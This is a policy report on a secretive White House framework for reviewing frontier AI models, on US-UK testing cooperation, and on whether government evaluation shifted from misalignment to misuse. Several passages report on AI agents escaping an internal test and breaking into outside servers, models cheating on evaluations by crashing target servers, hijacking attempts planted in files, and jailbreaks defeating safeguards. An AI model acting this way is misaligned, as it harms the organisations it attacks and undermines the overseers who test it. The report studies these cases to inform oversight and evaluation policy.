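On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been finished by its 1 August deadline but declined to describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the order doesn't classify the framework. The official said the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

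Staff from more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, reviewed the framework at the White House the next day. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government would give the details only to participating companies. It was unclear whether the framework was final, since Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) described the companies as reviewing a "current draft".

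People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. This is vaguer than the order, which ties coverage to performance on a hacking benchmark. The classified threshold may be more precise, but a company without access to it can't tell.

The framework excludes open models, which leaves a large gap. A developer can withdraw a closed model found to be dangerous after release, but nobody can recall an open model from everyone who has downloaded it. Review before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. The best defense of the exclusion is that open models have been some months behind closed ones, so the government will usually have seen similar abilities already.

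Other reported terms look sensible. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and log who did. These controls matter because collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems makes those systems a target, as the Congressional Research Service warned. Officials also asked companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release, which makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to fix what the testers find.

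高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the review together. Lutnick therefore seems to have had more influence than the order formally gave the Commerce Department.

The secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that companies the White House hadn't briefed would stay out because they didn't know the terms. At the same meeting, officials said they would hold a public event in August to promote the framework. The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

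### How voluntary is the review?

The government restricted two companies' models in June, before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released days earlier. Anthropic took them offline for everybody, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality.

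*Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit over the framework, states that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It adds that the government had never before used this export-control authority to control access to an AI model.

According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted because another company had warned it about a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, disputed the danger. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those in other publicly available models, including Chinese ones (AP, 2026).

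On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and four days later it lifted all the controls. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". So the intervention may have improved the safeguards, but the public has no government test results from before and after the changes to show by how much.

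OpenAI limited its release in response to a request, not an order. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. OpenAI complied reluctantly, but according to AP, the company also gave its own reasons for a phased release, including the model's greater capabilities and uncertainty about what it could do when combined with other tools. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July.

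| Model | Restriction began | What the government did | Wider access | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June | Export-control directive | Controls lifted 30 June | 18 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 12 June | Export-control directive | Small group 26 June; controls lifted 30 June | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | Request to limit the release | 9 July | 13 days |

These delays were short, all within the 30 days the order allows for government access. But no criteria were published, and customers didn't know when the delays would end. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest models. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House for its standards and the basis of the restrictions on Anthropic.

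Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot really refuse once the White House decides that a model poses a national security risk. Events in June partly support her view. The Commerce Department showed that it could take a model off the market within hours, and developers deciding whether to join the review now know this. Those that saw the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply-chain risk would have another reason to cooperate.

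The evidence doesn't show, however, that the government punishes companies for declining a review. It restricted Anthropic's models over a reported flaw, not over a refusal to submit them. No company is publicly known to have turned down the August framework, so outsiders don't know what would happen if one did. For now, "voluntary" accurately describes the order but gives a misleading picture of a developer's position.

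The order also doesn't cover disagreements. If the NSA wanted more time on day 30, or considered a model too dangerous to release, the developer could still legally release it under section 3. The government would then have to accept the release or use another law, as it did in June. The Commerce Department, which the order made only a consultant, holds the strongest power the government has used.

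### Self-policing and a new line to the White House

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration hasn't explained how it will check whether the companies comply, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November. As far as outsiders can see, the pact therefore adds little to government testing.

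On 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He had also commissioned his council of science and technology advisers to write a report on risks. The White House later told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the force, but it did not answer specific questions about the center or say whether the force would have any authority over it.

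The same story gave the clearest account of how control over the center has changed. Two former government officials said its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story did not identify. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and two unnamed people are thin evidence for a change nobody has announced. Their account is still plausible, because a White House official had reportedly been giving the center instructions since June.

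Critics worry that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. The concern is stronger because the White House also negotiates with the companies over releases. For example, officials might agree to a model's release, and the center might find the next day that the model's safeguards failed. Those officials would have the most to lose from the finding, and they could also decide whether to disclose it. There is no public evidence that White House officials have changed a test result.

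On the other hand, being close to the president could bring the center more prominence and money, and make its work more useful. The center can't stop a release, so its warnings matter only if someone with power acts on them, and the White House has shown it can get a release limited.

A formal reporting line could offer that benefit with less risk. The center has never been independent of politicians, since it belongs to a department run by a cabinet member. But with a written instruction, Congress could at least see who could overrule the testers. Under an informal arrangement, the Commerce Secretary remains officially answerable for decisions that somebody else may have made.

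### What the center stopped publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the article, which named Cairncross among those officials. The center could still test models and share its findings inside the government.

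The Journal described a rivalry behind the decision. The order was a victory for Bessent and Cairncross, but some other officials thought it gave a new group work that the center was already doing. Asked about this, a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, saying that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

Members of Congress soon asked about it. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios on 30 June, before the August questions that ABC News mentioned. In an August letter, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the reported block on publication and to explain why, according to press reports, the center had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. The letter also covered the center's missing findings on Chinese censorship.

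The pause was either partial or temporary. The center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute on 23 July. NIST's news list later included an item on GLM-5.3, a model that Z.ai released in mid-August. ABC News overstated the pause in November when it reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

All three items are about Chinese models, which suggests that the instruction was aimed mainly at reports on American ones. Officials may instead have approved these reports individually because they helped the US compete with China. The government has not published the instruction, so either explanation could be correct.

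In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI gave hacking results for three named American models, which also makes it hard to argue that scores for American models are too dangerous to publish.

| Model | Progress in building attacks on Chrome's code engine | Hacking puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
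| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI mostly compared Kimi K3 with averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", without naming those models in the text. This might reflect a stricter policy or the haste of a preliminary report, but two publications are too few to tell which.

The public's loss from the pause is also uncertain, because the center hadn't published separate reports on American models in the year before it either. The public may have lost reports that the center would have started to publish as its testing agreements expanded. It certainly lost the assurance that the center could publish an unwelcome result without asking the White House.

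Guidance on testing methods has continued to appear. Besides the November draft on measuring uplift, NIST lists new CAISSI guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. Such guidance can help every company that tests models to run tests safely and interpret them properly, and it may prevent accidents. But it doesn't report how any particular American model performed.

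### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, with some exemptions. It sent requests to the Treasury, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. It asked for the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms of participation, the legal authority for the review and the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

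The requests also covered GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July without naming its members. Congress was due to decide whether to extend the legal protections that companies rely on when they share information with the clearinghouse. Protect Democracy argued that legislators needed to see how the program worked before they voted. New models were also coming up for review every few weeks or months, so an answer that took a year would describe decisions made long before.

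The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days, and two other agencies missed the deadline to answer the request for faster handling. Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on 1 September. It explicitly left out the classified benchmark and threshold, which makes its case harder to dismiss as a demand for military secrets.

The government's first release came quickly. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described 132 pages with nearly all the substance blacked out. The pages showed that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. Later that month, the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy.

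The National Cyber Director's office then refused to hand over key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal may be lawful, because the act protects some confidential business information and internal deliberations. A contract with an AI company could contain confidential business information, but the finished framework is harder to describe as an internal deliberation because officials had already shown it to a group of companies.

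### What needs to be secret?

The government has a strong case for hiding test questions and working attacks, because developers could train their models on the answers and criminals could use the attacks. The case for hiding the threshold is reasonable but weaker. If a model became covered once it solved 60 percent of the tasks, a developer who knew this could submit a version that solved 59 percent. But the order allows the government to share its assessments with developers, who are the most likely to game the threshold.

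Test results are a harder case because they can guide attackers. A criminal who read the July scores could conclude that Mythos Preview was the better choice for building an attack, even though GPT-5.5 solved more puzzles. The scores would help the criminal only a little, since the UK institute had published detailed results on Mythos in April and companies publish their own in system cards. A report that a particular trick gets past a model's filters is far more dangerous, at least until the developer fixes them.

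The rules of the review are the least dangerous part to publish. An attacker gains little from knowing how many days the government gets or how a hospital can apply for early access. A company might reasonably want its contract kept confidential, but that justifies removing only some of its terms. The White House has not publicly explained why the rules need protection. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling".

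Without the rules, outsiders can't check for favoritism. Early access to a powerful model is valuable to a bank or a software company, especially if its competitors have to wait. The government has not named the trusted partners for Mythos 5 or explained how it chose them. The choices may have been sensible, but a company that was left out can't find out why.

Secrecy also makes technical mistakes harder to catch. Outsiders could see that the center's twelvefold figure for DeepSeek was weak evidence about Chinese models in general only because the center had published the rates behind it. They can't check a classified benchmark this way. The Federation of American Scientists similarly objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to notice an error.

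A case from summer 2026 shows how much companies and evaluators can disclose about a serious security failure. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions. Protect Democracy used the case to argue that safety research needs prompt disclosure. The case undercuts the idea that security findings about American models must be kept entirely secret, though the NSA may be unable to publish everything it knows because it may have learned about some attacks from secret sources.

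The center could publish more without giving attackers much help. It could release a score and a general description of the test while keeping the tasks secret, as the UK institute often does. It could give the developer time to fix a flaw before describing it. It could also publish a redacted report and send the full version to the congressional committees that oversee the work.

Any delay in publishing would have to be short. GPT-5.6 went from a limited preview to wide release in 13 days, so a report published six months later would be of little use to a customer deciding whether to adopt the model. One option is to publish the main scores at release and withhold only the details of unfixed flaws. Officials would also need to set a deadline for publishing those details, or the delay could easily become permanent.

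The Federation of American Scientists instead proposes letting outsiders with security clearances check the benchmark. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on the developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

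This would probably catch some technical errors, but it would slow the review. It would do less to counter political pressure, because the same department that oversees the NSA would choose the assessors. The assessors would be more convincing if they could send their disagreements directly to Congress, or publish an unclassified summary that the White House could redact for security but not rewrite.

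## Do the national institutes still share models, methods and findings?

The national institutes still share methods and some findings, but Britain's early access to American models depends on the White House. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. It reportedly dropped the request in October, and by December the UK institute had published tests of a new OpenAI model.

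### Joint tests by Britain and the United States

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they ran "separate but complementary" tests and gave Anthropic the findings before the model's release. The Sonnet tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards, but the o1 evaluation left out safeguards.

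Working together gives the institutes access to more specialists and more tests. When they attacked Claude's safeguards, the Americans used publicly known jailbreaks and the British added private ones. Both kinds got past the safeguards. For o1, hacking experts from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency read records of the American tests, and the British contributed 32 challenges that no outsiders had seen. Neither government had to publish everything, and Britain did not publish its biology findings on Claude.

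The other benefit is a check on each other's results. The hacking scores show why that matters.

| Model | US tests: new model vs best comparison model | UK apprentice-level tasks: new model vs best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% vs 35% | 36% vs 29% |
| o1 | 45% vs 35% | 46% vs 46% |

An official who saw only the American results might have concluded that the new Claude was no better at hacking than existing models and that o1 was clearly better. The British results suggested the opposite in both cases. Some of these gaps are tiny. One task in the American set of 40 is worth 2.5 percentage points, and the institutes warned that small differences could be noise. Seeing both sets of results would at least have stopped either government from reading too much into its own. But the institutes used different tasks, and each would have had to run the other's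 tests to establish whose results were closer to the truth.

A second team can also help when a model fails for reasons unrelated to its ability. US AISI and UK AISI found that the early version of o1 had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so they changed their test software to help it recover from errors. They still cautioned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher.

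The two institutes have not published a joint test of an American model since then. But both worked on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025, and they published the assessment of China's Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. To practice testing together, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot that autumn on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, using three public benchmarks. Their experts met every week to compare notes. NIST acknowledged that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart.

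In December 2025 the members also dropped "safety" from the network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, UK ministers said the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the network's mission was to build trust, which the government called vital to the adoption of AI.

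The United States took part in the first two joint tests published by the network but not the third, in July 2025, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Joint testing had been one of the network's main activities. The Commerce Department had renamed the US center a month before the third test, which suggests a connection, but there is no public explanation. Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025, so the network seems to have moved from testing models together to writing guidance together.

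The Americans did take part in the guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement that the members published in early 2026. Most are basic good practice, such as deciding what a test is for before running it and reporting uncertainty. One is more specific to an international group. It says testers should check how models perform in different languages and cultures, because safeguards that work in one may fail in another. NIST, the US standards agency, announced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

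### The July 2025 test of AI agents

The third exercise had nine participants and two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's part in detail.

The testers gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One agent ran on a large closed model and the other on a smaller open-weight model; the report names neither. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hijacking attempt. In a third group the request was ambiguous or carried a risk the user hadn't noticed, such as a password in one of the posts to be published. The tools were simulated, so mistakes could not hurt anyone.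 Two other models judged the agents' behavior, and then people did too.

The agent on the larger model passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average across languages, and the other agent passed about 23 percent. A failure didn't always mean dangerous behavior, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in the ambiguous tasks, by being unable to work the tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks ended in failures of execution.

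The exercise is also weak evidence about which languages are riskier. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. The testers also ran each combination of model and language only once. Results were slightly better in English overall, but not for both models.

The findings on the automated judges are more useful. The better judge disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Both tended to be too lenient. For example, when an agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, they treated the request as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on automated judges alone would miss many failures, and would probably miss more in languages that AI companies serve less well.

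Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the exercise and checked the answers in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model in any of the three exercises. They found no record of Canada running one either, so money alone doesn't explain the pattern. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the scoring tools. If Britain and Singapore stopped, it is unclear whether every other member could repeat the tests.

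### The guidance completed for Seoul

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a major machine learning conference, and the network completed its first best-practice document to coincide with the meeting. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside testers who want to run existing automated tests. It builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, the American draft guide to such tests, and refers readers to a joint paper by the UK institute and the US center on examining test logs.

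Its most practical advice is about how to get a model's best performance without overstating it. If a tester tries 20 wordings of the instructions and reports the highest score, that score will partly reflect luck. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups. With a 100-question benchmark, a tester might use four questions to explore, 70 to refine the instructions, and the last 26 only for the final score.

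Reserving a percentage of tasks for the final score works badly for small benchmarks. With the American set of 40 hacking tasks, only 8 to 12 would count toward that score, so a single task could move it by 8 to 13 percentage points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more than the share.

NAAIMES also tells testers to compare AI judges with human ones, keep full records, look for cheating, and state whether a model's safeguards were on. They should also report any output that mentions that the model may be in a test.

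The document is sensible, but it covers the easier part of the institutes' work. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, AI agents, tests of how models tend to behave, and studies of how much models help people. It also leaves out how to design a new test and interpret the results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the next round of guidance.

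Some members have published their own views on questions the network hasn't settled. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for dangerous material such as test questions on chemical weapons. France's institute recommends that testers with little money first ask what decision a result could change, then run a light test before an expensive one.

### The dispute over British access

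Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the UK institute first. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that similar American organizations did get access. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organizations and that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners in the US and abroad.

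The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had helped lead the new US review of AI models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

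A senior US official gave Politico two reasons for asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The first was to make sure that American systems were secure before other countries received the models, and the second was that "they're American companies". The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model. The policy must have been recent, because the UK institute had tested earlier models from both companies before release.

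The first reason has merit, because if a model can find flaws in widely used software, it makes sense to fix American networks before more people can use it. But giving a model to a few government testers in an allied country is very different from releasing it. Delay also matters, because a test that starts after the release can't help the developer fix a problem before customers run into it.

It is less clear how many models the request affected.

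| Model | Release | British access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved partners | Withheld |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly covered by the request; not confirmed as withheld |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly covered by the request; not confirmed as withheld |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | The institute tested a pre-release version |

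The two middle rows are based on *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which connected the request with the models both companies had launched that week. Neither company confirmed the connection to Kelly, so Mythos 5.1 is the only model that either is known to have withheld.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) says that neither the administration nor the two companies immediately responded to questions. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) says that the change also covered Google DeepMind and followed lobbying by Narayan. The next day Narayan confirmed that British testing before release would continue.

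Narayan was "very confident" of getting the latest models but wouldn't promise the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The two governments also still disagreed about regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safety standards, while Trump wanted American developers largely to police themselves.

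By December, OpenAI was clearly sharing models again. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives results for versions that ordinary customers can't get, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. For Anthropic, the evidence comes mostly from the October announcements, and none of that coverage mentions whether the institute later received Mythos 5.1.

### Why methods are easier to share than models

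An institute can't easily withdraw a method once it has published it. The US institute built the agents for its hacking tests of o1 with Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. The network now recommends Inspect and Singapore's equivalent, Moonshot, to testers everywhere. The September request didn't affect this, and a government that left the network could keep using both programs.

An unreleased closed model stays under its developer's control, and the developer answers to its home government. Britain can't download a copy in case it loses access. The White House apparently needed only a request to Anthropic to interrupt access, not a new law or even a formal order. A British law requiring early access might help, but the companies would then face conflicting demands from two governments, and the American one has more power over them.

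Open-weight models are the exception. The UK institute and the US center could test Kimi K3 a week after its release without asking anyone in Beijing for permission. In that narrow sense, Britain has more secure access to China's best open models than to America's best closed ones, though it gets the Chinese models only after release.

Singapore's institute, which has kept "safety" in its name, works largely with tests that don't need early access to models. It ran the network's multilingual tests on its own software, led the work on fraud and leaks, and has written about how to test complete AI products as well as the models inside them. A change in US policy would do little damage to that program. But Singapore may find a serious problem only after people have started using the product.

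## Did the security framing narrow evaluation from misalignment to misuse?

The security framing did not narrow evaluation in Britain, where the institute did more work on misalignment after it put "security" in its name. The US center's instructions did become narrower, but they directed it toward measuring China's progress at least as much as toward preventing misuse. The center published almost nothing about models acting against instructions until October 2026, after AI agents had escaped from several companies' tests that summer.

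Any narrowing should show in the tasks a government assigns, the work its testers publish, or what the testers may ask of a model. Outsiders can check the first two, but they know much less about the third in the US because the center's agreements with companies are unpublished. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that testing under the May 2026 agreements would concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The known terms neither bar the center from testing whether a model misbehaves without being asked to nor guarantee the access such a test needs.

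### The wording of the missions

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's June 2025 statement, Lutnick told the center to evaluate "capabilities" that might endanger national security and to focus on "demonstrable risks". The UK government's 2023 founding paper had covered "abilities and tendencies". The only tendency on Lutnick's list of tasks is "covert, malicious behavior", which the center is to look for in adversaries' systems. A tester who followed the list exactly would look for hidden misconduct in DeepSeek's models but only for dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's.

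Lutnick's wording still allows work on misalignment, though. His examples follow the words "such as", so they aren't a complete list, and a risk can become demonstrable. Loss of control was hard to call demonstrable in June 2025, but much easier after agents attacked real organizations in 2026. NIST still had the wording on the center's page in November 2026, so the center could take up misalignment without a new mandate.

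Later American instructions emphasized international competition. According to NIST, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the center to research and publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) gave the center five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping international conditions in favor of American AI, tracking the contest with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list doesn't name weapons, hacking, or misalignment. But "secure deployment" could cover nearly anything, so the list is weak evidence of what the staff work on.

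The British institute did not reduce its work on misalignment after the February 2025 announcement, even though the announcement looked just as narrow and all its examples were misuses. Kyle soon added risks from the models themselves, and in May the institute put autonomous systems on its research agenda.

It's also easy to overstate how much the US institute did on misalignment before its renaming. Its January 2025 draft guidance was about misuse, and the joint evaluations it published in late 2024 mostly measured abilities and, for Claude, safeguards. In a post by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), ARI president Brad Carson described the June 2025 change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission", which is fairly accurate for the published work.

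### What the US center has published since June 2025

The table sorts 15 publications from NIST's news list, the center's blog and its later announcements. It leaves out agreements, requests for comment and a few general posts.

| Main subject | Publications | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Competition with China | Reports on DeepSeek's 2025 models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Misuse | Hacking assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 | 2 |
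| Security of AI systems | Joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic; analysis of a hijacking competition | 2 |
| Misalignment | Practices for handling incidents with AI agents | 1 |
| Measurement methods | Cheating in tests; automated benchmarks; statistics; monitoring after release; the international network's points of agreement; uplift | 6 |

Each publication goes under the main question it answers. If that question is about harm, the row depends on who initiated the harmful act. Harm that a model's user intends is misuse, an outsider's attack on someone else's AI system is a security problem, and a harmful act that nobody asked for is misalignment. Some publications still fit several rows. For example, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with American ones, then covers its safeguards and its resistance to hijacking.

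Agent hijacking is a borderline case because an outsider causes it but the model misbehaves. Under the rule it is a security problem, and the US government draws the same distinction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, classifies actions that result from a planted instruction as "instructed" in a footnote, so they don't count as the main cause of a loss-of-control incident.

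However, hijacking tests do reveal something about a model's dispositions. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attacks by over 400 people on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, but some were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. NIST suggests that some attacks work widely because models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Researchers could learn a lot from these data about whose instructions a model follows, even though the work is labelled as security.

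The center's study of cheating is harder to classify. No outsider prompts a model to cheat, which points to misalignment. But Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating by its effect on the test, as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester built it. It recommends repairing the test by reading the logs, closing loopholes and giving clearer rules. It doesn't discuss what the behavior might mean outside a test. The study is therefore in the row for measurement methods.

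The same logs could support a study of misalignment. In at least 4.8 percent of logs from the center's version of CVE-Bench, the model succeeded by cheating, crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On a real network, that could cause an unwanted outage. The UK institute counted similar rule-breaking as misbehavior, but its rates aren't comparable because the two institutes tested different models on different tasks.

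Moving both borderline cases into the misalignment row would raise its total to three of the 15 publications. Competition and measurement methods would still account for nine, so the overall picture doesn't depend on the rule. But that picture is based only on what the center was allowed to publish, and the center may have tested American models for misalignment without telling anyone outside the government.

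### Can capability tests serve both purposes?

The best defense of the American emphasis is that a model can't do harm unasked unless it is capable of that harm. Suppose a model tries, unasked, to attack outsiders in a share *q* of its runs, and a share *c* of those attempts succeed. Successful unrequested attacks then occur in *q* × *c* of its runs. If *c* is close to zero, *q* hardly matters, and one hacking test reassures people worried about either criminals or runaway agents.

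This worked well in 2023, when models failed most apprentice-level hacking tasks, but it works badly once models succeed nearly every time. Suppose two models both succeed in 95 percent of attempts, but one tries an unrequested attack in 1 run out of 1,000 and the other in 1 out of 100,000. The first is 100 times as dangerous in this respect, yet both get the same score on a capability test.

Critics of relying on capability tests can therefore argue that propensity now needs its own tests, but those are expensive. If testers see no attack in *n* runs, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in the UK institute's Zero Energy range is $168. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost $504,000, or a twentieth of the US center's budget. At 15.4 hours each, with 100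 running at once, they would take 19 of the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, and they would test only one scenario.

Testers can save money by building a situation that strongly encourages misbehavior, so that it happens often enough to see in 25 runs. The UK institute did this after its July incident. But nobody knows how often real users will put a model in such a situation.

Knowing how a model was trained also helps testers assess its propensities much more than its capabilities. If a model breaks into a network, testers know it can do so, however it was trained. But a model may behave well because it saw similar scenarios in training or recognized the test. Testers have a better chance of finding out why it behaved well if they can read the training material and the model's full reasoning. The publicly known terms of the US agreements guarantee neither kind of access.

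In a comment, the evaluation organization Apollo Research asked NIST to address threats that could arise when companies use AI agents internally, particularly to automate their own AI research. A test shortly before public release comes too late to address these threats, because the model may already have been working inside the company for weeks.

These are reasons for a small center to start with capability, but they don't explain everything it left out. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer Z.ai, cites the center's September assessment of the model's hacking ability. The private company Irregular also tested the model's hacking and separately evaluated whether it broke instructions, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec,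 2026). Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so the center could have run both kinds of test without asking the developer for access.

For this model, misuse was arguably more urgent. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, and a criminal can misuse a model even if it doesn't misbehave by itself. That is a reason to test for misuse first, but not to leave misalignment testing to a private company.

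A government could leave propensity testing to developers, who know how their models were trained and have months to test them. But developers' results aren't always enough. OpenAI and the UK institute reached opposite conclusions about whether GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor, and OpenAI, unlike the institute, had a product to sell.

### Why the British institute didn't narrow

A security title does not force testers to drop misalignment. After Britain's institute took such a title in February 2025, it measured self-replication, looked for sabotage of safety research and funded alignment studies. The American center has never had "security" in its name, so if wording caused its evaluations to narrow, it was the wording of its task list.

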